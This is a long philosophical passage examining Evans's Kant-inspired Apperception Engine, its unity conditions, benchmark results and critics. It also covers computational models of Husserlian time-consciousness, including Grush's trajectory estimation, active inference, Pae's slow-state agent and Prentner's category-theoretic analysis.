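Kant thought that the senses supply *intuitions*, meaning representations of particular things or their particular features, such as the dirtiness of this jumper today. The senses do not supply the connections between intuitions. Someone standing close to a large house sees the door, then a window, then the roof. The views come one after another, but the parts of the house exist all at once. When the same person watches a jumper go from clean to dirty, the views also come one after another, but this time the thing itself has changed. The order of the views is not enough to tell the two cases apart, and Kant argued that the perceiver can do so only by bringing the views under rules. Seeing the jumper as having changed means taking the change to follow by a rule from something else, such as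 the wearer having wallowed in mud.

Commentators disagree about how much this requires. Béatrice Longuenesse thinks the perceiver need only be committed to looking for a rule, while Michael Friedman thinks the perceiver must already have one. Evans adopts the stronger reading, pointing out that a program cannot predict anything from the mere assumption that some rule exists. As Evans understands Kant, judgements have to back up even the order in which a perceiver sees things happen, whereas Husserl left most of this ordering to passive synthesis, below the level of judgement.

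The views must also belong to one consciousness. If one person saw only the door and another only the roof, neither would see a house. Kant said that the thought "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations, and he called the unity this requires the *unity of apperception*. *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) points out that "apperception" can mean either being self-consciously aware of something or fitting it together with other things into a coherent whole. The program models only the second of these.

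### Theories and the four kinds of unity

The input to the program is a sequence of sets of simple facts, $S = (S_1, \ldots, S_T)$, such as "sensor a is on" at step 2. Readings may be missing. The output is a theory $\theta = (\phi, I, R, C)$ with four parts:

- $\phi$ is the vocabulary. It lists the objects, the types they belong to, and the properties and relations they can have.
- $I$ is a set of initial facts.
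- $R$ is a set of rules. A *static* rule gives what else is true at the same step, and a *causal* rule gives what will be true at the next.
- $C$ is a set of constraints, which exclude certain combinations. One constraint might be that every sensor is either on or off but never both.

Rules and constraints have to be general, so the program can't write a special rule for sensor a. It also assumes that every fact stays true until an incompatible one replaces it, which is a simple way of dealing with the frame problem. Starting from the initial facts and applying the rules repeatedly gives a complete history, $\tau(\theta) = (A_1, A_2, \ldots)$, called the *trace* of the theory. The theory explains the readings if $S_t \subseteq A_t$ at every step, that is, if the trace contains every reading the program received.

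Evans and his co-workers do not think that this is enough for making sense of the readings. The theory must also have four kinds of unity, which they derive from Kant:

- *Spatial unity*: at every step, a chain of relations connects any two objects.
- *Conceptual unity*: every property and relation appears in some constraint. For properties, this means that each has alternatives that it excludes, as "on" excludes "off".
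- *Static unity*: the facts that are true at one step jointly satisfy the constraints and the static rules.
- *Temporal unity*: the causal rules lead from each step to the next.

"Space" is used very loosely here, since almost any relation can serve as a link in the chain. Evans defends this by arguing that Kant, in the first *Critique*, is mainly interested in space as the medium that holds appearances together, and only secondarily in its three dimensions.

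Many theories can satisfy all these conditions for the same readings, so the program looks for the shortest, measured by the total number of initial facts and simple statements in the rules. It works through vocabularies of increasing size, finds the shortest unified theory that each allows, and returns the shortest it has found when its time runs out.

### Two sensors and a hidden third

*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with two sensors, a and b. A dash marks a missing reading.

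| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | off | on | on | – | on | on | off | on | – |
| b | – | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | – | – |

One theory adds a third sensor, c, which never appears in the readings. The three stand in a ring: b is to the right of a, c is to the right of b, and a is to the right of c. At the start a and b are on and c is off. There are two causal rules, where the arrow leads to the next step:

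$$\text{right}(X,Y) \wedge \text{on}(X) \Rightarrow \text{on}(Y)$$
$$\text{right}(X,Y) \wedge \text{off}(X) \Rightarrow \text{off}(Y)$$

At each step, every sensor passes its state to the neighbour on its right. At step 2, a takes c's "off", while b and c take "on". The "off" reaches b at step 3 and returns to c at step 4, so both visible sensors are on again and the cycle repeats. This matches every reading in the table and fills the gaps. Both sensors must have been on at step 1 and will be on at step 10, a was off at step 5, and b was off at step 9. The theory has six initial facts and six statements in its rules, so its cost is 12.

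A rival theory has no hidden sensor. It gives each visible sensor a private counter that cycles through 1, 2 and 3. A sensor is on when its counter is at 1 or 2 and off when it is at 3. If a's counter starts at 2 and b's starts at 1, this theory also reproduces every reading. Its properties exclude one another as required, and its rules lead from each step to the next. Its cost is 14. But it lacks spatial unity, because nothing in it relates a to b.

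We can easily unify the rival theory by adding a relation $r$, two initial facts stating that a has $r$ to b and b has $r$ to a, and a constraint that every sensor has $r$ to exactly one other. This raises its cost to 16, and Evans and colleagues give this version as one of their examples. However, none of its rules uses $r$, so the relation only satisfies the unity condition, and the two sensors still have no influence on each other. A theory can therefore have spatial unity in the program's sense even though its objects don't influence one another. In this example, the preference for low cost leads to the more interesting theory, and would have done so without the unity condition.

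In another theory, of length 17, the sensors have no changing states of their own but travel past three fixed cells, two black and one white. This theory, the ring and the repaired counters differ greatly over what exists, but they all predict the same readings of a and b for ever, so no further reading from those sensors could decide between them. A viewer can walk round a die to check its far side, but the program has no such way to check for c. The only reason to choose c is that the theory containing it is shorter.

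### Results in five domains

The 2020 tests used short sequences of at most a few hundred bits each and allowed the program four hours per task on an ordinary desktop computer. A prediction counted as correct only if every hidden reading was right. For comparison, Evans and his co-workers tried two simple methods, predicting the same value every time and repeating the last state, and also trained two kinds of neural network.

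| Domain | Tasks | Apperception Engine | Better of the two guesses | Feed-forward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | 256 | 97.3% | 29.2% | 15.5% | 3.3% |
| Rhythms and tunes | 30 | 73.3% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Letter sequences | 30 | 76.7% | 33.3% | 17.9% | 18.7% |
| Combining two senses | 20 | 85.0% | not compared | not compared | not compared |
| Hidden objects | 20 | 90.0% | not compared | not compared | not compared |

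The cellular automata are rings of eleven cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible sets of rules for such a system, and the program was tested on all of them. Its input did not include which cells were next to each other. For one well-known automaton, Rule 110, it inferred the arrangement and reduced the eight cases of the official definition to two rules. In the seven tasks that it failed, it had found a unified theory that fitted all the readings but then made a wrong prediction. So a theory can meet all of Evans's requirements for making sense of a sequence and still be false. This is consistent with Evans's view, which he shares with Kant, that experience purports to represent the world correctly but may fail to do so.

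In the musical tasks, each sensor detected one note or drum. For "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the program's theory contained a finger that moves from note to note and presses each one, after which the sound fades. The program failed on eight of the thirty pieces because it found no unified theory within its time and memory limits.

The tasks that combine two senses are the closest to Husserl's question of how different appearances come to belong to one thing. Light sensors measured the cells of an automaton, while two touch sensors responded to two of the same cells. The vocabulary allowed no direct relation between sensors, so the program could achieve spatial unity only by attaching them all to a common set of cells behind the readings. A light reading and a touch reading then counted as effects of the same cell. In the tasks with hidden objects, things moved along the rows of a grid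 at different speeds, and an "eye" at the foot of each column detected only the nearest one. The program had to work out where the hidden objects were.

The program was also tested on 30 letter sequences, most of which came from a test devised by José Hernández-Orallo, one of the program's authors, or from Douglas Hofstadter's Seek Whence project, whose name is a pun on "sequence". One of them, which Hofstadter called the project's theme song, is b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, b, e, b. The five b's in a row make the pattern hard to see. It is a repeating group of three letters, b–x–b, where x moves one letter through the alphabet each time. The program found the pattern by assuming three hidden cells that a sensor visits in turn. Two of the cells always contain b, and the middle one moves on by a letter whenever the sensor visits it. The program solved 23 of the 30 sequences.

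Evans and colleagues describe this as human-level performance. Their evidence about humans comes from a 1986 study in which 25 students worked on a smaller set of Seek Whence problems, the "Blackburn dozen". The students did not attempt the same thirty puzzles as the program, so the comparison is loose. It is still impressive that a program not written for such puzzles solved so many with no practice and no special knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet.

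The comparison with neural networks is also narrower than the table suggests. Each network could train only on the single sequence it was given, because the program had nothing else to learn from either. The 2020 paper attributes the networks' poor scores to this restriction. The results therefore show how much a learner can learn from a very short sequence if it starts with the right assumptions. They provide little evidence about networks already trained on enormous amounts of other material.

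To find out which assumptions mattered, the team removed them one at a time. Without conceptual unity, accuracy fell to 5.3% on the automata, 6.7% on the letters and zero on the music. This is because facts persist until an incompatible one replaces them, and without constraints no two facts are incompatible, so a sensor that has been on stays on for ever, even after it has also gone off. Removing spatial unity hardly mattered. The score on the automata dropped to 95.7%, the program solved one fewer letter sequence, and the musical results did not change. Every trace has temporal unity by definition, and the team did not test static unity separately. The experiments therefore support Kant's idea that concepts must exclude one another much more strongly than they support the idea that all objects must be connected in one space. Evans and colleagues concede that some domains may not need spatial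 unity, and mention that the philosopher P. F. Strawson had already doubted whether it was necessary. It would probably matter most in the tasks that combined two senses, but the team did not rerun those without it.

### From raw input to a theory

In these experiments, the program received readings already sorted into "on" and "off" or into letters. In *Making sense of raw input* (2021), Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues removed this restriction by adding a neural network that sorts raw input into classes. The network's weights are all 0 or 1, so it can be written as part of the same logical problem as the theory. The program can then look for the classes and the rules together.

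Suppose that the sequence is a, b, a, b, a, b, but the program sees only pairs of digits, with 00 or 01 for each a and 10 or 11 for each b. It could put the first two patterns in one class and the other two in another, with a theory in which the classes alternate. Or it could put all four in one class and conclude that nothing ever happens. Both theories are unified, and the second is much shorter. To prevent the program from choosing it, Evans and colleagues added a penalty for coarse classes:

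$$\text{penalty} = \text{cost of the theory} + \sum_{t} \log_2 n_t,$$

where $n_t$ is the number of different raw patterns in the class to which the reading at step $t$ belongs. The alternating theory costs 5, and each of the six readings shares its class with one other pattern, so the penalty is $5 + 6 \times 1 = 11$. The theory in which nothing happens costs 1, but each class has four patterns, so the penalty is $1 + 6 \times 2 = 13$. The program picks the theory that notices the difference. They justify the formula by probability theory, and Evans acknowledges that Kant gives no guidance on how to choose between unified interpretations.

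Evans concludes from this that better theories should make people's perception more vivid, because fine differences are worth noticing only if the perceiver has a theory that explains how they behave. The formula favours theories that explain finer distinctions, but it is a rule for choosing between models, not evidence about how things look to anyone. The small child who is startled by a hollow die seems to see it quite vividly without much of a theory.

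The program also used its theories to interpret unclear input. In one test, the team replaced the numbers in Hofstadter's puzzles with hard-to-read images of handwritten digits. A pretrained network rated the last image in the theme song as more likely to be a 6 than a 1, but the program read it as a 1 because no comparably simple theory of the whole sequence allowed a 6. The program handled a few unclear images, but its accuracy fell sharply when ten of the roughly twelve images in a sequence were unclear.

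In another test, the program received a series of noisy pictures from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid, along with the player's moves. The team wanted exactly correct rules because small errors add up. A model that is right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting a hundred steps right in a row. From a single 17-step game, the program found rules for how the man and the blocks move that are provably correct for boards of any size, though they leave out the conditions under which a push is impossible. It needed up to 48 hours for each game, and the team had told it where the grid squares were.

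Evans later used noisy readings from two light sensors to model Kant's example of the house. The program received fifty readings one at a time and had to determine whether each neighbouring pair belonged to the same moment or to successive ones, which allows $2^{49}$ arrangements, about 563 trillion. It sorted the readings into moments, again posited an unseen third sensor, and gave that sensor a particular shade of grey at every moment. Evans's version of Kant requires this because every judgement about an object must be supported by a definite intuition. The result is more like Minsky's defaults than Husserl's horizon, because the program fills in an exact shade that could have been different.

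### Who chose the vocabulary

Sorin Baiasu, a philosopher at Keele University, recalls an older objection in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter criticised BACON, a program whose makers credited it with rediscovering Kepler's third law of planetary motion. BACON started from data that people had already put into a form close to the answer. Finding that form is the hard part of discovery, and the programmers had done it themselves.

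A version of this criticism applies to the Apperception Engine. For the musical tasks, its starting vocabulary included a type of object called "finger", the order of the notes and the levels of loudness. For the tasks with two senses, the vocabulary included the eleven cells behind the sensor readings, along with relations for placing sensors in those cells. The program inferred which sensor belonged to which cell and how the cells behaved, but it did not have to infer that there were cells.

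Evans and his co-workers reply that they supplied the vocabularies only to save time, since a general procedure that uses no knowledge of the domain would eventually reach every one of them. They also checked that the program could learn the order of the alphabet from a simpler task and use it later. Finally, they point out that the program itself invents many of the properties in its theories, such as the counters in the rival theory of the two sensors, and that these properties get their meaning entirely from their place in the rules.

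The first answer is correct in principle but doesn't help much in practice, since "eventually" may mean far longer than four hours. The third brings back the difficulty about formal and material rules. A property defined only by its place in the rules fits anything with the same pattern, just as the wheel of squiggles fitted both a die and a crossroads.

The objection is weaker against the program's most general features. Its designers also decided that it could describe the world only as objects, properties, relations and laws, but Kant held that a mind must bring these forms to its sensations because it could not get them from those sensations. A program modelled on Kant ought to have them from the start. The particular language that Evans chose does need defending. For example, it cannot state that something exists without naming it, and it lacks many of the forms of judgement in Kant's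 table. Evans says he chose a simple language because richer ones make the search too hard. He also preferred explicit rules to rules hidden in a neural network's weights, since it is unclear how anyone would check a network for the four kinds of unity.

### Unity in a theory and unity for a subject

Baiasu accepts that the program performs about as well as people on its puzzles, but he calls the further claim that such a program is a *cognitive agent* unwarranted. He names self-consciousness as the challenge in his chapter's title. In the same volume, Tobias Schlicht quotes a similar objection that the Kant scholar Henry Allison made to a functionalist reading of Kant. Allison wrote that treating cognition as information processing leaves out "its self-conscious, apperceptive character".

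Evans agrees that the program implements no aspect of self-consciousness, and he lists this as one of six respects in which it falls short of Kant. Within Kant's unity of apperception, he distinguishes *synthetic unity*, the connection of intuitions under rules, from *analytic unity*, the ability to attach "I think" to each of them. Kant held that analytic unity depends on synthetic unity, and the program attempts only synthetic unity.

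The disagreement is therefore about whether synthetic unity is enough for experience. Evans considers a weaker reading of Kant, on which experience requires unified intuitions and perhaps something else, but adopts a stronger one, on which experience *is* unified intuition. If the stronger reading is right, and the program's unity is the unity Kant meant, then the program has experience by definition.

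This seems too quick. If we printed the theory of the ring on a card, the card would contain a theory with all four kinds of unity, but nobody would say that it experiences anything. Evans can answer that the unity has to come from an activity. He reads Kant as claiming that I must unify *my own* intuitions, through processes within me that I do not consciously carry out. The card does nothing, while the program builds its theory from its own readings. But a weather service also does this when it combines measurements from hundreds of stations into one consistent account of the weather, and we do not infer from this that the service experiences the weather.

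Evans has a deeper answer. For Kant, the conditions for perceiving a single world are the same as the conditions for there being a self who perceives it, so a unified world would require a subject. This answer depends on whether the program's four conditions are the ones Kant had in mind. They are probably too weak, since the repaired theory of the two counters meets them with a relation that connects nothing. Baiasu also argues that, for Kant, even intuitions result from a synthesis that the unity of apperception makes possible, whereas Evans reads Kant as holding that the senses deliver intuitions by themselves. If Baiasu is right, the program starts too late, because producing the intuitions it receives already requires a subject.

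Evans admits that the program is given its sensors as lasting objects, whereas Kant's perceiver would have to work out that two readings came from the same lasting thing. This is independent evidence that the program starts after some of the synthesis Kant describes has already been done. Evans also prefers to read Kant as holding that the object of an intuition exists only within the act of intuiting it, as a circle drawn in the air exists only while someone draws it. One of his reasons is that a computer can implement this reading, while nobody knows how to implement one on which the mind is simply in contact with things. That is a sensible reason to choose a design, but it isn't evidence that the design captures what Kant meant by experience.

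Evans plans to add self-consciousness by letting the program perceive some of its own activity, such as forming a belief or using a rule. It would then have to construct a theory of its own workings as well as one of the world. This would model what Kant called *inner sense*, and the program could be wrong about its own workings, just as Kant thought people could be wrong about their own minds. But to be self-conscious, the program would also have to take its theory to be about *itself*, and the four conditions don't explain what that would involve.

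### A sequence given all at once

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what we should say about a chair that vanishes when we go to fetch it, returns, and vanishes again. We have no rules ready for such a case, and we do not feel we need them. Some readers conclude that no rule-based account of the mind can be right. Evans replies that Wittgenstein shows only that no *fixed* set of rules is enough. Kant's perceiver keeps making new rules as experience continues, and Kant thought that someone who settled permanently on one set would have become a kind of machine.

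This is a good reply on Kant's behalf, but it does not describe the program very well. The Apperception Engine receives the entire sequence at once, builds a theory, and stops. If one more reading arrives, it has to start over. By Kant's standard, as Evans explains it, each finished theory is a fixed set of rules. Evans and his co-workers have proposed that the program store what it learns from one sequence and build on it in the next.

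The program's treatment of space and time is also limited. Kant thought of both as wholes that the mind divides into parts. The program instead builds regions of space from smaller pieces, and it cannot insert a new moment between two it has received, so it cannot represent water slowly filling a bath. Soeteman's extension addresses this by having the program construct space and time.

Because the program receives everything at once, it also never has to hold on to anything. Kant's account includes a *synthesis of reproduction*, which brings back earlier stages when they are no longer present to the senses. Without it, a person looking over the house would no longer have the door in mind by the time they reached the roof. Evans left it out because the readings from step 1 are still there when the program deals with step 10. They are stored together in memory and numbered, like the slips in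 the drawer of the Chinese room. The program can work out that sensor a was off before sensor b was, but at no point in its work is one reading just past and another still to come.

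## Computer models of the experience of time

Mensch's reply to Searle treats intentionality as a process in time. On this account, a machine needs more than a store of earlier readings to have intentionality, and the Apperception Engine has only such a store. Since the 1990s, several researchers have tried to work out what kind of program or brain process could produce Husserl's retention and protention.

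A computer model of the experience of time must treat earlier events as earlier and anticipate what is likely to come next. It must also let later events change what earlier ones count as, as happens when someone discovers that a die they took to be solid is hollow.

Bogotá and Djebbara (2023), in *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology*, set two criteria for any computer model of experienced time. Whatever the model treats as the present must include something corresponding to the just past and something corresponding to what is about to happen. The model must also connect this experienced order with the order of events in clock time. Borrowing a phrase from the neuroscientist Francisco Varela, they call Husserl's analysis of time an "acid test" for attempts to bring phenomenology into science, because Husserl thought that every other synthesis presupposes the synthesis of time.

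### States that depend on the past

In *Wooden Iron?*, Tim van Gelder defined time-consciousness as awareness of things that last, such as tunes and tides, *as* lasting, and not simply as consciousness that takes place in time. He thought he could find Husserl's structure in a neural network that recognised patterns of sound. We can picture the network's state at any moment as a point in an abstract space. Each sound moves the point, and a familiar pattern moves it towards a region specific to that pattern. Van Gelder identified retention with the way the point's location depends on the sounds so far, and protention with the way the point is already heading somewhere.

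The philosopher Rick Grush criticised this proposal and several similar ones in a 2006 article on how to connect Husserl with computational neuroscience. He objected that the present state of almost any physical system depends on its past and helps determine its future. The position and speed of a billiard ball depend on how the cue struck it and determine where it will go next, but the ball has no retention of the cue. Van Gelder's network does more than the ball, since it is sensitive to order and responds differently to C, D, E than to E, D, C. But a combination lock is also sensitive to order, since it opens only if someone dials the numbers in the right sequence. By the third number the lock's state depends on the first two, but nothing in the lock is about them.

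Grush made a related criticism of the philosopher Dan Lloyd, who had trained networks on brain scans. Given the scan from one moment, a network could partly reconstruct the scans from just before and just after. Lloyd took this as a sign of retention and protention. However, it shows only that a brain state carries information about neighbouring brain states, whereas Husserl's listener is aware of the previous note, not of a previous brain state. In both cases, Grush thought, the modeller had described the timing of the representing states but not what they represent about time.

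### Grush's trajectory estimates

Engineers who track a moving object often use a method called a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the object should be now, compares this with a new measurement, and settles on a value in between, nearer to whichever source is more reliable. The result is an estimate of one state, the present one. Grush proposed that the brain estimates a short stretch of states instead. At time $t$ it has

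$$(\hat{x}_{t-k|t},\; \ldots,\; \hat{x}_{t|t},\; \ldots,\; \hat{x}_{t+l|t}),$$

where $\hat{x}_{t-k|t}$ is the estimate, made at $t$, of where the object was $k$ steps earlier, and $\hat{x}_{t+l|t}$ is the estimate, also made at $t$, of where it will be $l$ steps later. The earlier part does the work of retention and the later part that of protention.

Suppose a bead slides along a rail. It starts at 0 cm and normally moves 10 cm at each step, though sometimes a little more or less. A sensor measures its position with errors of about the same size as these irregularities, so a tracker should give equal weight to the rule of motion and the readings. It can do this by choosing the positions that minimize the sum of the squared disagreements with the rule and the readings.

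At step 1 the rule predicts 10 and the sensor reads 14. The tracker minimises $(x_1-10)^2+(x_1-14)^2$, which gives 12. It therefore expects the bead at 22 at step 2 and at 32 at step 3. But at step 2 the sensor reads only 17. The tracker now has to minimise

$$(x_1-10)^2+(x_1-14)^2+(x_2-x_1-10)^2+(x_2-17)^2.$$

The smallest total is 18, with $x_1=11$ and $x_2=19$. If the tracker had kept the bead's position at step 1 fixed at 12, the best value for step 2 would have been 19.5, and the total would have been 20.5. So the low reading at step 2 is also evidence that the bead had travelled less far by step 1 than the tracker first estimated.

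| | Position at step 1 | Position at step 2 | Position at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 14 | 17 | – |
| Estimate made at step 1 | 12 | 22 (expected) | 32 (expected) |
| Estimate made at step 2 | 11 (revised) | 19 | 29 (expected) |

A Kalman filter would estimate the bead's position as 12 at step 1 and 19 at step 2, and would never revise the first estimate. A memory would contain the readings 14 and 17. At step 2, the trajectory tracker puts the bead's step 1 position at 11, which matches neither the old reading nor the old estimate. This is much closer to what Husserl described than the drawer of slips in the Chinese room, because the tracker's estimate of the past is part of its present estimate and changes with it.

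Grush's evidence that people do something similar comes partly from illusions. In one, called the cutaneous rabbit, an experimenter quickly taps a person's wrist several times and then taps several times near the elbow. The person feels taps hopping up the forearm at places that nobody touched. Without the taps near the elbow, the person feels all of the early taps at the wrist. The later taps therefore affect where the person feels the earlier ones, just as the reading of 17 changed the estimate of the bead's earlier position from 12 to 11.

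The illusion supports the model of the processing, but it doesn't show which estimates the person experiences. Perhaps the person feels the second tap at the wrist for an instant, and the revision then replaces both the feeling and the memory of it. Or perhaps the brain delays the feeling until the later taps have arrived. Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that, over such short intervals, no fact could settle which description is correct. Whether or not they were right, the tracker doesn't help us choose, since it only produces one estimate after another.

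Grush's trajectories are also short, reaching about a tenth of a second in each direction. At a moderate pace, each of the first notes of "Frère Jacques" lasts around half a second. The estimate could cover the onset of the E but would not reach back to the first C. The model suits the bead and the taps, but something else would have to explain the tune.

### Active inference

The most ambitious current models use *active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain perception and action together. According to this theory, an agent receives only sensory data, never their causes. It therefore needs a *generative model*, which contains assumptions about what hidden causes there might be, how they change, and what data each would produce. The agent perceives by finding the causes that best explain the data. If its predictions are wrong, it can revise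 its beliefs or act to get different data. A viewer who expects a five on the far side of a die and sees what looks like a two can conclude that someone misnumbered the die, or lean closer to check.

A quantity called *free energy* governs both responses. It is lower when the agent's beliefs predict the data well, and higher the further those beliefs move from what the agent believed before. An agent that keeps free energy low therefore fits its beliefs to the data without abandoning everything it has learned whenever a reading is odd.

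In the simplest version, the generative model has two main parts. $\mathbf{A}$ gives the probability of each observation for each hidden state, and $\mathbf{B}$ gives the probability that one state follows another. *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology* quotes the rule for updating beliefs, leaving out the agent's choice of actions:

$$\mathbf{s}_\tau = \sigma\big(\ln \mathbf{B}_{\tau-1}\mathbf{s}_{\tau-1} + \ln \mathbf{B}_\tau\cdot\mathbf{s}_{\tau+1} + \ln \mathbf{A}\cdot o_\tau\big)$$

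Here $\mathbf{s}_\tau$ is the agent's belief about the state at time $\tau$, given as a probability for each possible state, and $o_\tau$ is the observation at that time. The three terms represent what the belief about the previous state, the belief about the next state, and the observation each imply about the state at time $\tau$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and $\sigma$ rescales the results so they sum to one.

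Imagine someone hears "Frère Jacques" in a noisy room and cannot be sure whether the third note was an E or an F. The earlier notes favour E by four to one, and the muffled sound favours F by two to one. Together they favour E by four to two, a probability of about 67%. The next note is clearly a C. Suppose a C is three times as likely here after an E as after an F. The odds become twelve to two, and the probability that the third note was an E rises to about 86%. As with the bead, a later event has changed the belief about an earlier one.

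### Husserl's terms in a generative model

*Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* describes Husserl's account of time as highly compatible with this kind of updating. It builds on earlier work in which some of the same researchers matched his terms to parts of the model. The terms and parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Husserl | Generative model |
|---|---|
| Sensory data | The observations, $o_\tau$ |
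| Retention | Beliefs about earlier states, which $\mathbf{B}$ carries forward into the present belief |
| Primal impression | The change that the current observation makes to the belief |
| Protention | Predictions of the next states and observations |
| Fulfilment and disappointment | Small and large prediction errors |
| Horizon | The observations that the model makes probable for each action open to the agent |

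The entry for the horizon improves on the rule $F(p,k)$ for the die because a generative model gives each appearance a probability, whereas $F$ only divides appearances into those the die allows and those it doesn't. Someone who plays dice puts nearly all the probability for the far side on a five, while a novice spreads it over many possible markings. But the simple version of the model has a fixed list of states and observations, so it cannot give even a low probability to a hollow die if its designer never listed one. Husserl's horizon has no such list, so the model has a version of the problem Minsky had with his frames.

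Bogotá and Djebbara match the terms differently. They label the previous state's contribution *protention*, the next state's contribution *primal impression*, and the observation's contribution *retention*. The first label makes some sense, because when the E sounds, the D matters partly through the expectation it has created, which they call a "prior protention". To make the labels fit, though, they also have to change the times the terms refer to. For example, they move the observation from the present to one step earlier.

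Both schemes are intelligible and use the same equation, so the equation alone does not determine which of its terms is retention. The wheel of squiggles was ambiguous in the same way, since it tracked both a die and a crossroads. Mensch's defenders could answer that one scheme will explain human experience better. But they would then be using facts about human experience to interpret the mathematics, and they would have no comparable facts about a machine whose experience was in doubt.

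The most useful part of Bogotá and Djebbara's analysis is probably their notation, $\mathbf{s}_\tau^t$, for an agent's belief at clock time $t$ about the moment $\tau$. In the bead example, the belief about step 1 is 12 at clock step 1 and 11 at clock step 2. To describe this revision, a model needs two time indices, one for when the estimate occurs and one for when the estimated event occurred. Grush found this distinction missing in van Gelder's account.

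They hoped that the two indices would also deal with the problem that experience seems to flow, while most computer models jump from one step to the next. In their network each step depends on both its neighbours, so the steps overlap. They are still separate steps, but that may not matter, because a jumpy process can represent something smooth. People see smooth motion in a film, for example, although it consists of separate frames. Anyone who concludes from the steps that the represented time must be jumpy has again confused the states with what they represent.

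Bogotá and Djebbara also point out that active inference without the choice of actions reduces to a hidden Markov model, and that their analysis applies in principle to every hidden Markov model that updates in a similar way. Engineers have used such models for decades to transcribe speech and find genes in DNA. If the two criteria were enough for an experience of time, much of this software would have had one. Bogotá and Djebbara don't draw this conclusion, since they offer the criteria as necessary conditions for a model. Someone who wanted to use the criteria as a test for experience would have to add a good deal to them.

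### An agent with a slow internal state

In active inference, an agent learns by reducing its prediction errors. Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, used the same principle to build an agent that is meant to have a simple form of perspective. A perspective in this sense is how a situation strikes someone before they have formed a judgement, as when a half-full glass seems enough to one person and too little to another. Pae thinks such a perspective affects everything the person perceives, normally goes unnoticed by them, changes how they use information, and persists while the details of a situation change. Pae built the first three features into the agent's design and tested for the fourth.

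At each step the agent receives an observation of eight numbers and a record of its last action. A network turns these into a fast state, $z$. A slow state of twelve numbers, $g$, then changes a little in response:

$$g_t = (1-d)\,g_{t-1} + d\,h_t.$$

In this formula $h_t$ depends on the fast state and the last action, and the number $d$ sets how quickly $g$ can change. The agent uses both $z$ and $g$ to choose whether to stay put or move in one of four directions. It receives no rewards. Training improves its predictions of the next observation, penalises sudden changes in $g$, and makes actions that led to bad predictions less likely. Pae stopped the training signal for the choice of actions from altering $g$, so that $g$ would not become just another tool for choosing well.

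The agent's environment is a grid with three zones of five by nine squares, which differ only in how noisy the observations are. The noise level is 0.6 in one outer zone, 0.3 in the middle and 0.05 in the other outer zone. After 48,000 steps of training, the agent spent nearly all its time in the quietest zone, where it could predict best. Pae then swapped the noise levels of the two outer zones every 40 steps and recorded both where $g$ lay on a line between its average values under the two arrangements and how evenly the agent spread its probabilities over the five actions.

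The score for $g$ rose gradually after a swap in one direction and fell after a swap in the other. Pae found that the two curves differed in shape, so $g$ depended on which arrangement the agent had come from. The spread of the action probabilities fluctuated widely but hardly depended on the direction of the swap. Pae calls the behaviour of $g$ *hysteresis*, a term from physics for a state that depends on its history as well as present conditions. Pae proposes it as a measurable signature of "perspective-like subjectivity", but writes that it does not amount to full subjectivity.

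Some of this result follows from the design, because the formula for $g$ is a running average, which always lags behind. If $d$ were 0.1 and $h$ switched suddenly to a new value, $g$ would have covered only about 65% of the distance after ten steps. A thermometer in a thick glass case lags in the same way when moved between a warm room and a cold one. The shapes of the two curves are more informative than the lag, but ordinary magnets, which nobody thinks have a perspective, also show hysteresis.

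The comparison with the action probabilities is also weaker than it looks. An agent can be equally undecided under both arrangements, so there was little reason to expect this quantity to depend on the direction of the swap. If $g$ shapes how the agent deals with its surroundings, changing $g$ alone should change what the agent does. Pae lists that experiment as future work.

Even if the experiment succeeds, $g$ will be a trace of the past and not yet an awareness of it. When its score is halfway between the two averages, we can't tell from the score alone whether the agent has just left the first arrangement or the second. The bead tracker contains separate estimates for different moments. Pae's slow state blends the moments, so it has less of the structure of retention than the bead tracker, although Pae drew more directly on phenomenology in designing it.

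### Category theory and the order of experiences

In *Categorical AI phenomenology*, Prentner (2026) looks for a general mathematical description of how experiences are related, which could apply to both brains and computers. Prentner uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the arrows between them. In a category, an arrow from $x$ to $y$ and an arrow from $y$ to $z$ always combine into an arrow from $x$ to $z$. Prentner chose category theory because phenomenology also studies relations, above all those between the experiences a person is having and the ones they could have.

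Prentner begins with a set of possible states and a table of how they are related, for instance by similarity or by one leading to another. In a demonstration, the states were 50 successive points in a series of artificial data, each described by five numbers. A program reduced the five numbers to three, computed the similarity of each pair of points, and joined the pairs whose similarity reached a chosen threshold. Groups in which every point was joined to every other became the objects of a category, with an arrow from each group to any larger group that contained it.

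The program then lowered the threshold and counted the separate pieces and closed loops. As more points joined up, the number of pieces fell to one. Prentner interprets the pieces as "islands of experience" and the single remaining piece as a unified field of experience. The number of loops peaked at a threshold of about 0.65. Prentner interprets the loops as recurring paths through experience, and the peak as a stage at which the field is connected but still varied enough to be ambiguous.

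These interpretations go well beyond what the counts show. The measure of similarity runs from −1 to 1, so at a threshold of −1 every point is joined to every other, whatever the data are. Fifty temperature readings from fifty towns would also end up as one piece. Unity at some threshold is therefore uninformative, though the threshold at which it appears indicates how alike the points are. The analyst, not the system under study, also moves the threshold, as Prentner acknowledges.

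More importantly for time, Prentner's program discards the order of the points before it counts anything, because the links between successive points would probably have distorted the counts. Prentner checked that shuffling the points does not change the results. If each point stood for a moment of hearing "Frère Jacques", the tune would get the same counts forwards, backwards and scrambled. Prentner names this as a limitation and has so far only sketched a remedy. The program would count once with links of similarity alone and once with links only between points close together in time, then compare the two. Retention, primal impression and protention would become three connected families of mappings between categories. This would at least make the counts sensitive to order.

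### Succession in the model and in experience

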